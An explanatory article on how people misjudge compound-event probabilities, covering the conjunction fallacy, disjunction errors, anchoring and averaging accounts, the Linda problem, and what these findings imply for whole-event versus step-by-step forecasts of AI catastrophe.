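# Judging compound events: why whole-event estimates run high, step-by-step estimates run low, and what that means for AI catastrophe forecasts

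## Compound events and two ways to estimate them

A compound event combines other events with "and" or "or". Examples are "the drug passes its trials and wins approval" and "at least one of the aircraft's engines fails". Psychologists have studied how people judge the chances of such events since at least the 1950s. Most plans and most accidents have this structure, as do many forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end in catastrophe. People can estimate the probability of a compound event by judging the whole outcome directly, or by judging the parts and combining them arithmetically, and the two methods often give different results.

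Suppose a project succeeds only if all five of its steps succeed, and each step has a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. Multiplying these chances gives 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is a step-by-step estimate, which researchers also call decomposed or stagewise. Someone who hears the same description and estimates the overall chance without multiplying may well say 80%, which is a whole-event estimate, or what researchers call a holistic one.

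Few real judgments are purely whole-event or purely step-by-step. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a range between the two in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The chance of beating a given poker hand is at one end, because a player can work it out by counting cards. The chance that a witness is telling the truth is at the other, because people normally judge it in one go. Their example in between is a sports fan who reasons that the team will reach the playoffs if it beats one rival, or if that rival loses twice elsewhere. The fan has split the event into parts but still judges each part by feel. Tversky and Kahneman thought that splitting gives some protection against error, and that outside games of chance some intuition always remains. Multiplication also magnifies errors in the inputs. If the five steps really have a 95% chance each, the project has a 77%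 chance, and a judge who is five points too low on every step ends up eighteen points too low on the total.

### Conjunctions and the chain rule

A conjunction is a compound event that happens only if all its parts happen. It can never be more probable than any one of its parts, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not A and B are related.

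Calculating the exact probability of a conjunction requires conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B assuming A has happened. In ordinary speech, it is easy to confuse this with the probability that both happen. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students what percentage of the men in a health survey were over 55 and had also had a heart attack, and the average answer was 30%. Another group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and the average was 59%. The first figure has to be lower because only some of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that when one event is a plausible cause of another, people find the conditional question more natural, and its higher answer pulls up their estimate of the conjunction.

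The chain rule connects the two kinds of probability. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The first factor is the share of all cases in which A happens. The second is the share of those cases in which B also happens, and the third is the share of cases with both A and B in which C happens too. Each further event adds a factor that is conditional on all the events before it. The rule holds whether or not the events are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how an AI-caused disaster might become a permanent loss for humanity, relies on this point when it calculates the probability that a catastrophe both happens and proves existential.

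Multiplying unconditional probabilities instead gives the wrong answer when the events are not independent. Imagine three commuter trains that leave a town every morning. Over 100 mornings each train runs late on 20, so each has a 0.2 probability of being late. Snow on the line causes nearly all the lateness, so the late mornings largely coincide. The first two trains are both late on 16 mornings, and all three are late on 15. The chain rule gives the correct probability that all three are late, 20/100 × 16/20 × 15/16 = 0.15. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, about one-nineteenth of the correct value.

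Multiplying the steps' unconditional probabilities gives too low an estimate when the steps tend to happen together and too high an estimate when they make each other less likely. For example, if two rival firms each have a 50% chance of winning a single contract, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both win, even though only one can.

This slip is hard to avoid. To estimate a probability for step four, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which steps one to three have already succeeded, with whatever that would reveal about the people and forces involved, and it is tempting to judge step four as it looks from today. This is one of the complaints behind the "multiple-stage fallacy", AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for reaching a misleadingly small probability by listing many required stages and multiplying. A related problem arises when a forecaster conditions every figure on the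 same starting point and on nothing else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* has three such figures, all conditional on one catastrophe, and notes that their product is valid only under conditional independence. This means that once the catastrophe has happened, learning how one of the three turned out would not change an observer's estimates of the other two.

### "All succeed" and "at least one fails"

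A disjunction is a compound event that happens if at least one of its parts happens, so it is at least as likely as each of its parts. But Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rate "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone.

Every conjunction has a matching disjunction. Either all five steps of the project succeed or at least one fails, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If success has a 59% chance, failure somewhere has a 41% chance. A person who puts success at 80% has therefore implicitly put failure at 20%. Overestimating the conjunction and underestimating the disjunction are the same error of 21 percentage points, but 80% is about a third above the right figure for success, while 20% is less than half the right figure for failure.

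Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, observed that people choosing between gambles overrated conjunctions and underrated disjunctions because their estimates stayed too close to the probabilities of the components. Tversky and Kahneman similarly remarked that a plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which is easy to picture, while an equally probable failure may be spread over many unlikely mishaps, none of which seems worth worrying about by itself.

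People do not always do the subtraction. The person who says 80% for "all succeed" may, a week later, say 35% for "at least one fails". Those two answers add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong, but you can't tell which from the sum alone.

### Fallacy, overestimation and incoherence

Writers on this subject often use "the conjunction fallacy" for any judgment of a conjunction that seems too high. This usage conflates the fallacy itself with overestimation and incoherence, though each of the three can occur without at least one of the others.

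The conjunction fallacy is judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. Most people do this when they say that a fictional woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This ranking breaks a rule of probability, so we can detect the error without knowing any true probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman used "fallacy" only when people compared the two events directly, and "conjunction error" when one group judged the conjunction and another judged the part.

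Conjunction overestimation means giving a conjunction a probability above its true value, so detecting it requires knowing the true value. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, used boxes of marbles on a computer screen, for which the true probabilities were known. Students watched repeated draws from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from single boxes and from pairs of boxes. Their estimates were on average 0.03 to 0.04 too high for single boxes and 0.17 to 0.18 too high for pairs. In about half of the trials with pairs, the students also committed the conjunction fallacy.

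Two or more estimates are incoherent when they conflict under the rules of probability. The conjunction fallacy is one kind of incoherence, but a judge can also be incoherent by going too low, an error with no well-known name. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, a study of everyday inference, gives an example. If a person gives two events a probability of 0.6 each, the probability they give to both happening must lie between 0.2 and 0.6 to be coherent. An answer of 0.7 is the fallacy, and an answer of 0.1 is too low.

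Suppose one box holds 50% black marbles and another holds 80%, and a person draws one marble from each. Because the draws are independent, the true chance that both marbles are black is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

| Judged chance, first box | Judged chance, second box | Judged chance, both | Fallacy? | Overestimation? | Incoherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | No | Yes | Yes |
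| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | No | Yes | No |

The judge in the third row commits the conjunction fallacy but still underestimates the conjunction's probability. The judge in the last row multiplies correctly but overestimates by more than the judge in the second row, who doesn't multiply correctly.

In the five-step project, each 90% is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the only coherent estimate for the whole project is 59%. An estimate of 80% therefore contradicts the step estimates. If the 90% figures were unconditional, any estimate from 50% to 90% would be coherent, including 80%.

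Much of the older evidence, unlike the evidence from marbles, is open to this worry. In an early experiment that Nilsson and colleagues describe, the psychologist Wyer had people estimate how likely someone was to have each of two attributes, and how likely to have both. The estimates for both were systematically higher than the product of the estimates for each. That is overestimation only relative to people's own numbers, and it is not clearly incoherent, since someone who thinks the two attributes tend to go together should give a figure above the product.

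### Why coherence is not accuracy

Psychologists distinguish two standards for a good judgment. In *How generalizable is good judgment*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call judgments coherent if they are consistent with the axioms of probability or logic, and correspondent if they agree with the truth, which is what most people mean by accuracy. The judgments in the last row of the table are coherent but not correspondent.

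*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) explains how coherence and accuracy are connected. Perfectly accurate probabilities are coherent, because the true probabilities are. Under reasonable measures of accuracy, any incoherent set of estimates also has at least one coherent alternative that is more accurate however events turn out. But a judge who removes an incoherence can easily change the wrong number. The person who said 90% for each of five steps and 80% for the whole can satisfy the chain rule by cutting the 80% to 59%, or by raising each step to about 95.6%. If the step estimates were the better judgments, the second change makes them worse.

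The earlier studies that Zhu and colleagues review mostly found little sign that more coherent people are also more accurate. More expert doctors gave more accurate estimates but no more coherent ones, and among professional economists the correlation between coherence and accuracy was close to zero. Zhu and colleagues then ran a larger test on 45 novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts, using card combinations from poker, where the right answer can be calculated. They scored each person's coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so that carelessness on a single question could not produce the link by itself. Of the 30 correlations they calculated for each group, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the amateurs and 27 for the experts, and none was significantly negative. They also argue from a model that the link is too weak to detect in some of the earlier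 set-ups. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, likewise report earlier research in which giving more weight to coherent judges made a group's combined estimate more accurate. Coherence therefore seems to be a useful sign of a good judge, but a weak guide to whether a particular estimate is right.

Much of this research has measured coherence rather than accuracy, largely because the true answer is often unknown. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that theorists came to treat coherence as the standard for rational belief because objective measurements of probability are often unavailable. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, whose 1996 book is quoted at length in the *Introduction to the special issue* of a journal on this distinction, observed that for some judgments a test of accuracy may not exist even in principle.

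### The case of AI catastrophe

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are close to being such judgments. Public figures have mostly given whole-event estimates. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), industry leaders have in interviews mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% for p(doom), the common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The same paper breaks p(doom) into a chain of four probabilities, and its authors knew of no expert estimates for any of them. Specialists in risk assessment tend to favour step-by-step estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) makes it a basic principle to split a complex scenario into steps rather than estimate the whole at once.

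One set of forecasters has tried something like both methods. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) to review a report in which Joe Carlsmith argued from six premises that AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they put the probability that all the premises hold by 2070 at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Asked separately, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability across the board) if AGI arrives by 2070, which they thought 40% likely. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than double the figure from the premises. The later deadline and the different definitions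 must account for some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

With marbles or poker hands, a researcher can compare both estimates with the known probability and see which method came closer. AI catastrophe forecasts can't be checked this way because there is no record of past AI catastrophes, and the outcome of one event would be little evidence about which method is more accurate. If whole-event estimates of conjunctions tend to run high and products of many steps tend to run low, a forecaster with one estimate of each kind has some reason to think the truth lies between them, but that is not much help when one is several times the other. To decide which estimate deserves more weight, the forecaster needs to know how large each error is and which ways of asking the question produce it.

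## Overrating "all of these" and underrating "any of these"

Much of the evidence that people overestimate conjunctions when they judge them as a whole comes from experiments with marbles, spinners and short written scenarios. In one of the simplest, people chose which of two events to bet on and gave no numerical estimates.

### Betting on the less likely event

Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a simple event and a gamble on a compound event made up of several simple ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three of the events in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The simple event was drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and half white, which has a probability of 0.50. The conjunction was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back before the next draw, which has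 a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The disjunction was drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of never drawing red is 0.9⁷, so the chance of at least one red is about 0.52.

A significant majority preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the simple event. People also preferred betting on the simple event to betting on at least one red in seven draws. In both comparisons, most people bet on the less likely event.

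The mistake lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points. A choice between bets also shows the direction of an error but not its size. Someone who prefers to bet on seven reds in a row presumably thinks its chance is above 0.50, but their estimate could be 0.51 or 0.85.

The two wrong choices are still consistent with each other because, with the colours swapped, the disjunction is the failure of the conjunction. A person who gives the conjunction a probability of 0.60 and the disjunction 0.40 is coherent but wrong by 12 percentage points on each.

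*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) describes a 1969 experiment in which Slovic found a similar preference. People were much more willing to play a gamble that required four likely events to all happen than one that required a single, less likely event, even though the chance of winning was the same. An equivalent choice would be between four independent events with an 80% chance each and a single event with a 41% chance.

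### Starting from one part and adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to anchoring, in which people estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, usually by too little. In the marble gambles, the obvious starting value is the probability of success on a single draw. The judge has to adjust from 0.90 down to 0.48 for the conjunction, and from 0.10 up to 0.52 for the disjunction. A judge who covers only three-quarters of the distance stops at 0.58 for the conjunction and 0.42 for the disjunction. Anyone who covers less than about 95% of the distance will choose the wrong bet both times.

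An estimate that stays too close to the probabilities of the parts is therefore too high for a conjunction and too low for a disjunction. The error should also grow with the number of parts. With twenty draws from the 90% bag, the chance of all reds is 0.12, and the judge who moves three-quarters of the way from 0.90 to 0.12 stops at 0.32.

Tversky and Kahneman had separate evidence that people adjust too little from a starting number. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

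In another experiment, which resembles the marble problem more closely, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little. This shortcut gives too low an estimate for whole numbers, because their product keeps growing, but would give too high an estimate for probabilities, because their product keeps shrinking. In the marble problem, someone who works out that three reds in a row have a 73% chance and then guesses the rest is likely to stop well above the correct 48%.

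Tversky and Kahneman therefore expected people to be too optimistic about projects such as developing a new product, which need a series of things to go right. A nuclear reactor or a human body fails if any essential component fails, so they expected people to underestimate the risk of failure even when they judge each component correctly.

### Averaging the parts

In the marble gambles, all seven draws have the same probability, so a judge's starting point is clear. When the parts have different probabilities, anchoring alone does not determine which one a judge starts from. Averaging theories avoid this problem by using all the probabilities at once.

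In the version that Nilsson and colleagues tested, the judge takes a weighted average of two probabilities and gives more weight to the lower one:

judged P(A and B) = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability)

Here β is between 0.5 and 1, and they set it at 0.8. For the boxes with 50% and 80% black marbles, where the right answer is 0.40, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56. Whenever the two probabilities differ and β is below 1, the weighted average is higher than the lower probability, so the rule produces the conjunction fallacy.

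Nilsson and colleagues cite simulations by Juslin and others in which averaging ranked conjunctions by likelihood about as well as multiplying did when the judge had only rough estimates of the parts. Averaging may also be easier to do in one's head, since it involves adding a large fraction of one number to a small fraction of another. A person who only needs to know which of several joint outcomes is most likely may therefore lose little by averaging, but the estimates themselves will be too high.

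This would explain the results when Nilsson and colleagues gave students more experience of the boxes in their first experiment. By the second round, the students estimated single boxes better. They also ranked the pairs better, with the correlation between their estimates and the true values rising from 0.41 to 0.62, but their average overestimation of the pairs hardly changed. Among the students who gave reasonably consistent answers, averaging predicted the estimates better than multiplying did for 14 of 19 in the first round and 13 of 21 in the second.

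Their second experiment tested whether the difficulty lay in doing the calculation while remembering the inputs. In each of three rounds, 41 students watched 100 draws from each of four boxes and estimated the chance of drawing a coloured marble from each box. About half the students could see their estimates written on the boxes on the screen while they judged pairs, and the rest had to remember them. Students who could see their estimates overestimated the pairs by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for the others.

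The aid helped some students more than others. By the final round, eight of the 20 students with the aid committed the conjunction fallacy in fewer than 10% of trials, and six committed it in more than 90%. Students who multiplied became more accurate when they could see their numbers. Students who averaged became more consistent, and committed the fallacy more often than averagers without the aid. The six who nearly always committed it also gave the most stable answers from one round to the next, which is hard to explain if random noise causes the fallacy.

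Most of these students had taken at least one statistics course, and because the draws were independent, they needed only to multiply two numbers. The experiment shows that knowing the probabilities of the parts is not enough to make a whole-event estimate accurate. It does not show how well multiplication works when the parts depend on each other or when the judge estimates them poorly.

People may also use more than one method. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied both the kind of event (repetitive or unique, with or without causal links) and the response format (percentages or chances). People appeared to use different strategies in different situations, and all of the strategies led to overestimation. The direction of the error is therefore better established than its cause, and evidence that people average in one experiment doesn't guarantee that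 they average in another.

### Judging "A or B"

People who average probabilities should also underestimate disjunctions, because the average of two different probabilities is below the higher one, and "A or B" is at least as likely as the likelier of the two. Carlson and Yates proposed this explanation and suggested that the word "or" might make people think of a compromise.

They asked people to rank events by likelihood, including two single events and their disjunction, "A or B". The events in the first study came from current news, such as Ronald Reagan carrying the South in the coming election and the film *Breakin'* missing a Best Picture nomination. In each problem, more than half of the people ranked the disjunction below at least one of its parts. In the second study, with 174 students and three new problems, this happened over 80% of the time. Changing the wording to "A or B, or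 both", in case people took "A or B" to exclude both happening, made no detectable difference.

Averaging predicts that people will rank "A or B" between A and B, and in the second study this was usually the most common answer. But between 11% and 41% of the students, depending on the problem and on how likely they thought the events were, ranked "A or B" below both A and B, which averaging can't produce. The task also allowed no ties, so a student who thought "A or B" exactly as likely as A had to rank one above the other, which probably inflated the error rate. Two earlier studies reported substantial violations, and three reported few.

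Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, used ratings from 0 to 100 instead of rankings and found lower error rates. Their participants read five short descriptions of people, including the well-known Linda, and committed the conjunction fallacy in an average of 1.86 of the five cases. Those who judged disjunctions worded to include "or both" rated them below one of the parts in an average of 1.78 cases.

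Fisk and colleagues propose that most people start from only one part of a compound event, the less likely part for "and" and the more likely part for "or". People then adjust that estimate up or down more or less at random. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people instead adjust in the right direction but stop too soon. If people sometimes adjust in the wrong direction, they will sometimes rate a conjunction above its less likely part, which is the conjunction fallacy.

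Their statistical analysis fitted this idea fairly well. Only the less likely part predicted ratings of conjunctions, and only the more likely part predicted ratings of disjunctions. They also tested a consequence of the addition rule, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B): a conjunction must fall below its less likely part by exactly as much as the disjunction rises above its more likely part. If A has a probability of 0.3, B has 0.8 and both together have 0.2, then "A or B" has 0.9, and each gap is 0.1. In people's ratings, the two gaps were uncorrelated in all five scenarios.

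This is weaker evidence against averaging than it may seem, because an average that puts 80% of the weight on the less likely part gives the more likely part only a small influence, which a study of 80 people could easily miss. Among people who committed the conjunction fallacy, the effect of the more likely part barely reached statistical significance in one analysis, as averaging would predict.

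### Cumulative risk

Disjunctions matter most in practice when a small risk recurs. If a hazard has a 1% chance of causing an accident each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. A judge who starts from 1% and adjusts too little will give a much lower estimate.

Fischhoff tested a similar problem, with 12 different gambles instead of one repeated risk. Each gamble used a set of three spinners and paid off only if all three arrows landed in the black. The true chance was 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002, depending on the set. After judging each set, people estimated the probability that at least one of the 12 would pay off. The correct answer is 0.455.

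Every group of participants underestimated the chance of at least one win, given the chances they had assigned to the individual sets. The gap was largest among people who regularly judged a set of three spinners more likely to succeed than its least likely spinner. They gave the sets an average probability of 0.34, which would put the chance of at least one win above 99%.

When Fischhoff also asked how many of the 12 sets would pay off, everyone instead expected more wins than the true average of 0.57. Even the people who respected the conjunction rule gave answers about three times what their own estimates implied. Someone judging a recurring risk might therefore overestimate the number of accidents to expect and underestimate the chance of having at least one.

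### Where the errors weaken

Both errors vary a great deal between people. In Fischhoff's main experiment, 45% of participants broke the conjunction rule in at most two of the 12 sets, while 27% broke it in at least ten. Fisk and colleagues also found that people were fairly consistent. Those who committed the fallacy about Ollie, a man with a violin degree who might also be an expert mountaineer, committed it in an average of 2.1 of the four other scenarios, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. An average overestimate can therefore come from one group that is nearly right and another that is badly wrong.

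The conjunction fallacy also becomes rare when all the parts are unlikely. Carlson and Yates found in 1986 that people often judge a conjunction more likely than both of its parts when both parts seem likely, but rarely otherwise. They proposed that people treat likely events as positive quantities and unlikely events as negative ones, and add them up for "and". Two positives make a larger positive, so the conjunction seems likelier than either part. A positive and a negative give a sum in between, so the conjunction seems likelier than the unlikely part but less likely than the likely one. Two negatives make the conjunction seem less likely than either part, as it should.

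Even participants who generally obeyed the conjunction rule overestimated, however. They gave Fischhoff's sets with a true chance of 0.002 an average probability at least five times too high. In one of these sets, each spinner had about a 13% chance of landing in the black. Their estimates for the 0.125 sets were only about ten times their estimates for the 0.002 sets, when they should have been about 60 times as high. Answering 1% when the true chance is 0.2% is an error of less than one percentage point, which matters little to someone choosing between ordinary bets, but for a rare disaster it would mean expecting five times too many.

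Estimates also fell when one part was much less likely than the others. The chance that all three spinners succeed is 0.125 whether each has a 50% chance or their chances are 25%, 59% and 84%. Yet participants who generally obeyed the conjunction rule gave estimates about twice as high for three equal spinners as for the most uneven sets. They may have lowered their estimates because they noticed the least likely spinner. But Fischhoff always showed that spinner first, so they may have anchored on the first number they saw.

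## The Linda problem and what it shows

In gambling experiments like Bar-Hillel's, people know the probabilities of the parts or can observe them. The best-known experiment on conjunctions gave people no probabilities at all. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable:

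- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of these students, 85% chose the longer statement. This breaks the conjunction rule, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

The two researchers had started with a harder version, in which people ranked eight statements about Linda, including the two that mattered. They expected people to notice the overlap, but 89% of undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. Practising physicians made the same error when they ranked symptoms for a patient with, for example, a blood clot in the lung. Across five such problems, an average of 91% judged a typical symptom together with an atypical one more likely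 than the atypical one alone.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried several ways of making the relation between the two statements about Linda more obvious.

| Task | People | Share who favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
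| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

They suggested that betting helped because it makes people think about the cases where one bet pays and the other doesn't. Training in statistics helped only when people saw the two statements side by side, so it seems to have taught them to recognise the rule when they saw that it applied, without changing their first impression of Linda.

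Explaining the rule helped little. Another group of 58 students read an argument for each answer. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of them.

### Judging by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman attributed these answers to representativeness, or how closely a case fits a person's mental picture of a category. When asked how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller, people instead judge how much she resembles a typical one and report that as the probability. Linda fits the picture of a feminist bank teller better than that of a bank teller, so the conjunction seems more probable.

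To check this, they asked 88 other students to rank the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. Of the three, 85% put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" last, which is a reasonable order for resemblance. The average rankings for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98 across all the statements. When the researchers removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

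Resemblance can rise as a description becomes more specific, while probability can only fall or stay the same. In another of their examples, 68% of a group of Stanford students said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing over 135 pounds. Yet 78% of a different group said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. People could therefore tell resemblance from probability when the question made the difference clear.

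A plausible cause can make a combined event seem more probable than one of its parts, just as a good fit with a description can. The researchers told 115 students that a survey of adult men had included a Mr F., chosen by chance. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of a different man, Mr G., the share fell to 29%, although the probability of each part was unchanged.

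This counts against the idea that people average the parts, since an average would be the same in both versions. In another problem, about a runner, 48% of students ranked a conjunction above both of its parts, and an average can't be higher than both. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that averaging might explain some errors when people have numbers for the parts, as they do with marbles. The errors in the two kinds of experiment may therefore have different causes.

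### Did people misunderstand the question?

The main objection to the Linda problem is that people answered a sensible question, but not the one the researchers meant to ask. Critics have traced the misunderstanding to three different parts of the wording.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that most people take "probable" to mean something like "possible" or "conceivable", which would not be a mistake about mathematical probability. This may explain part of the difference between 85% and 56% in the Linda problem, but it can't explain why 56% still chose the conjunction in the betting version, which did not ask which statement was more probable. It also can't explain the results of another bet. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they picked came up when a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was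 the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die.

Another possibility is that people hear "Linda is a bank teller", when it stands next to the longer statement, as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their ranking reasonable. The version with "whether or not" rules out that reading, and 57% still made the error, compared with 82% for the plain wording. Some of the original answers may therefore have come from this misreading, but most probably did not. The physicians could have made a similar mistake, but when the researchers asked 62 of them, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

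Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, addressed this objection by adding the missing alternative. They asked which group would be the most numerous among 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians: people with blond hair, people with blond hair and blue eyes, or people with blond hair and without blue eyes. Even with the third option available, 46% chose the blond and blue-eyed group, and 61% in total chose one of the two conjunctions.

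The third objection is that people may read "and" as "or". "We invited friends and colleagues", for example, normally includes friends who aren't colleagues. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, asked people how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Afterwards, people shaded the group they had in mind on a diagram of two overlapping circles. Of 59 people, 45 shaded the overlap, and their average estimate was 10. The other 14 shaded both circles entirely, and their average was 59. A separate group who estimated the number of bank tellers gave an average of 7, not significantly different from 10. The whole effect in this experiment thus came from the quarter of participants who had understood "and" as "or".

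However, this ambiguity comes from joining two plural nouns. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that it does not arise in the original statement that Linda "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

They also argued that "and" can suggest a cause. In one problem, students judged which was more probable: a fall of at least 15% in teenage smoking, or a rise in tobacco tax and the same fall in smoking. Of the 80 students, 64 chose the conjunction. Asked for the best paraphrase of it, 35 of these 64 picked one with "and then", "and therefore" or an explicit statement of cause. Only two of the 16 students who followed the conjunction rule picked such a paraphrase. Students who chose a paraphrase without judging any probability picked temporal or causal versions about as often, so people had not simply invented this reading to justify their answers.

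Someone who reads the conjunction causally may estimate the chance that smoking falls if the tax rises. This conditional probability can correctly be higher than the overall chance that smoking falls. In another experiment, one group estimated the conjunction and another the conditional, and their average estimates were 26% and 27%.

Tentori and colleagues had already replied that replacing a conjunction with a conditional probability only describes how someone arrives at the fallacy. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, later disputed Hertwig and colleagues' case and re-examined their data. The earlier health survey also gives some reason to doubt that people simply estimate the conditional probability instead of the conjunction. Students who committed the fallacy in that survey gave the conjunction an average of 45%, well below the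 59% that others gave the conditional.

A causal reading of "and" does little to explain the Linda answers, since people don't think working in a bank makes her a feminist. In the tobacco problem, 29 of the 64 students who chose the conjunction said that plain "and" best matched their understanding. Hertwig and colleagues accept that some of these students may have made a genuine error, but conclude that earlier studies exaggerated how many people make one.

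### Asking for frequencies

The most effective way to reduce the error is to ask for counts instead of percentages. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey problem, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, and 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error, and 11% did if they also estimated the number of men over 55. Picturing 100 individual men probably makes it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

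Asking for counts instead of probabilities also helps with the Linda problem. In one study by Hertwig and Gigerenzer, participants estimated how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each group, and none of them gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

However, the error rate depends heavily on whether people estimate or rank. Hertwig found in 1995 that 21 of 25 people made the error when they ranked groups of women by size, compared with 3 of 23 when they estimated the size of each group. When Hertwig and colleagues asked for four estimates in a version of the Scandinavian problem, 17% of participants broke the rule. Writing down numbers may help people notice a contradiction they would overlook when choosing the largest group.

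Kahneman and Tversky objected in 1996 that people who estimate both categories can see how the two are related, a hint people rarely get in ordinary life. When they gave the frequency version to separate groups of people, with each group estimating only one category, the average estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was again higher than the average for "bank tellers".

### The adversarial collaboration

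Hertwig thought that this last result came from the ambiguous "and". He and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter with joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one target group. Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with his proposed wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "or". Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

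The experiments differed in how many filler items, or unrelated categories such as "high school teachers", the participants also judged. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a team supervised by Gilad Feldman, later repeated the study without fillers on 1,032 people. The average estimates for Linda were:

| Target group | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers | 2021 replication, no fillers |
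|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the 2001 experiments, Kahneman's prediction held when there were fillers and Hertwig's held when there were none, which neither man had expected. They agreed that fillers lead people to compare the target with something else and that this makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why.

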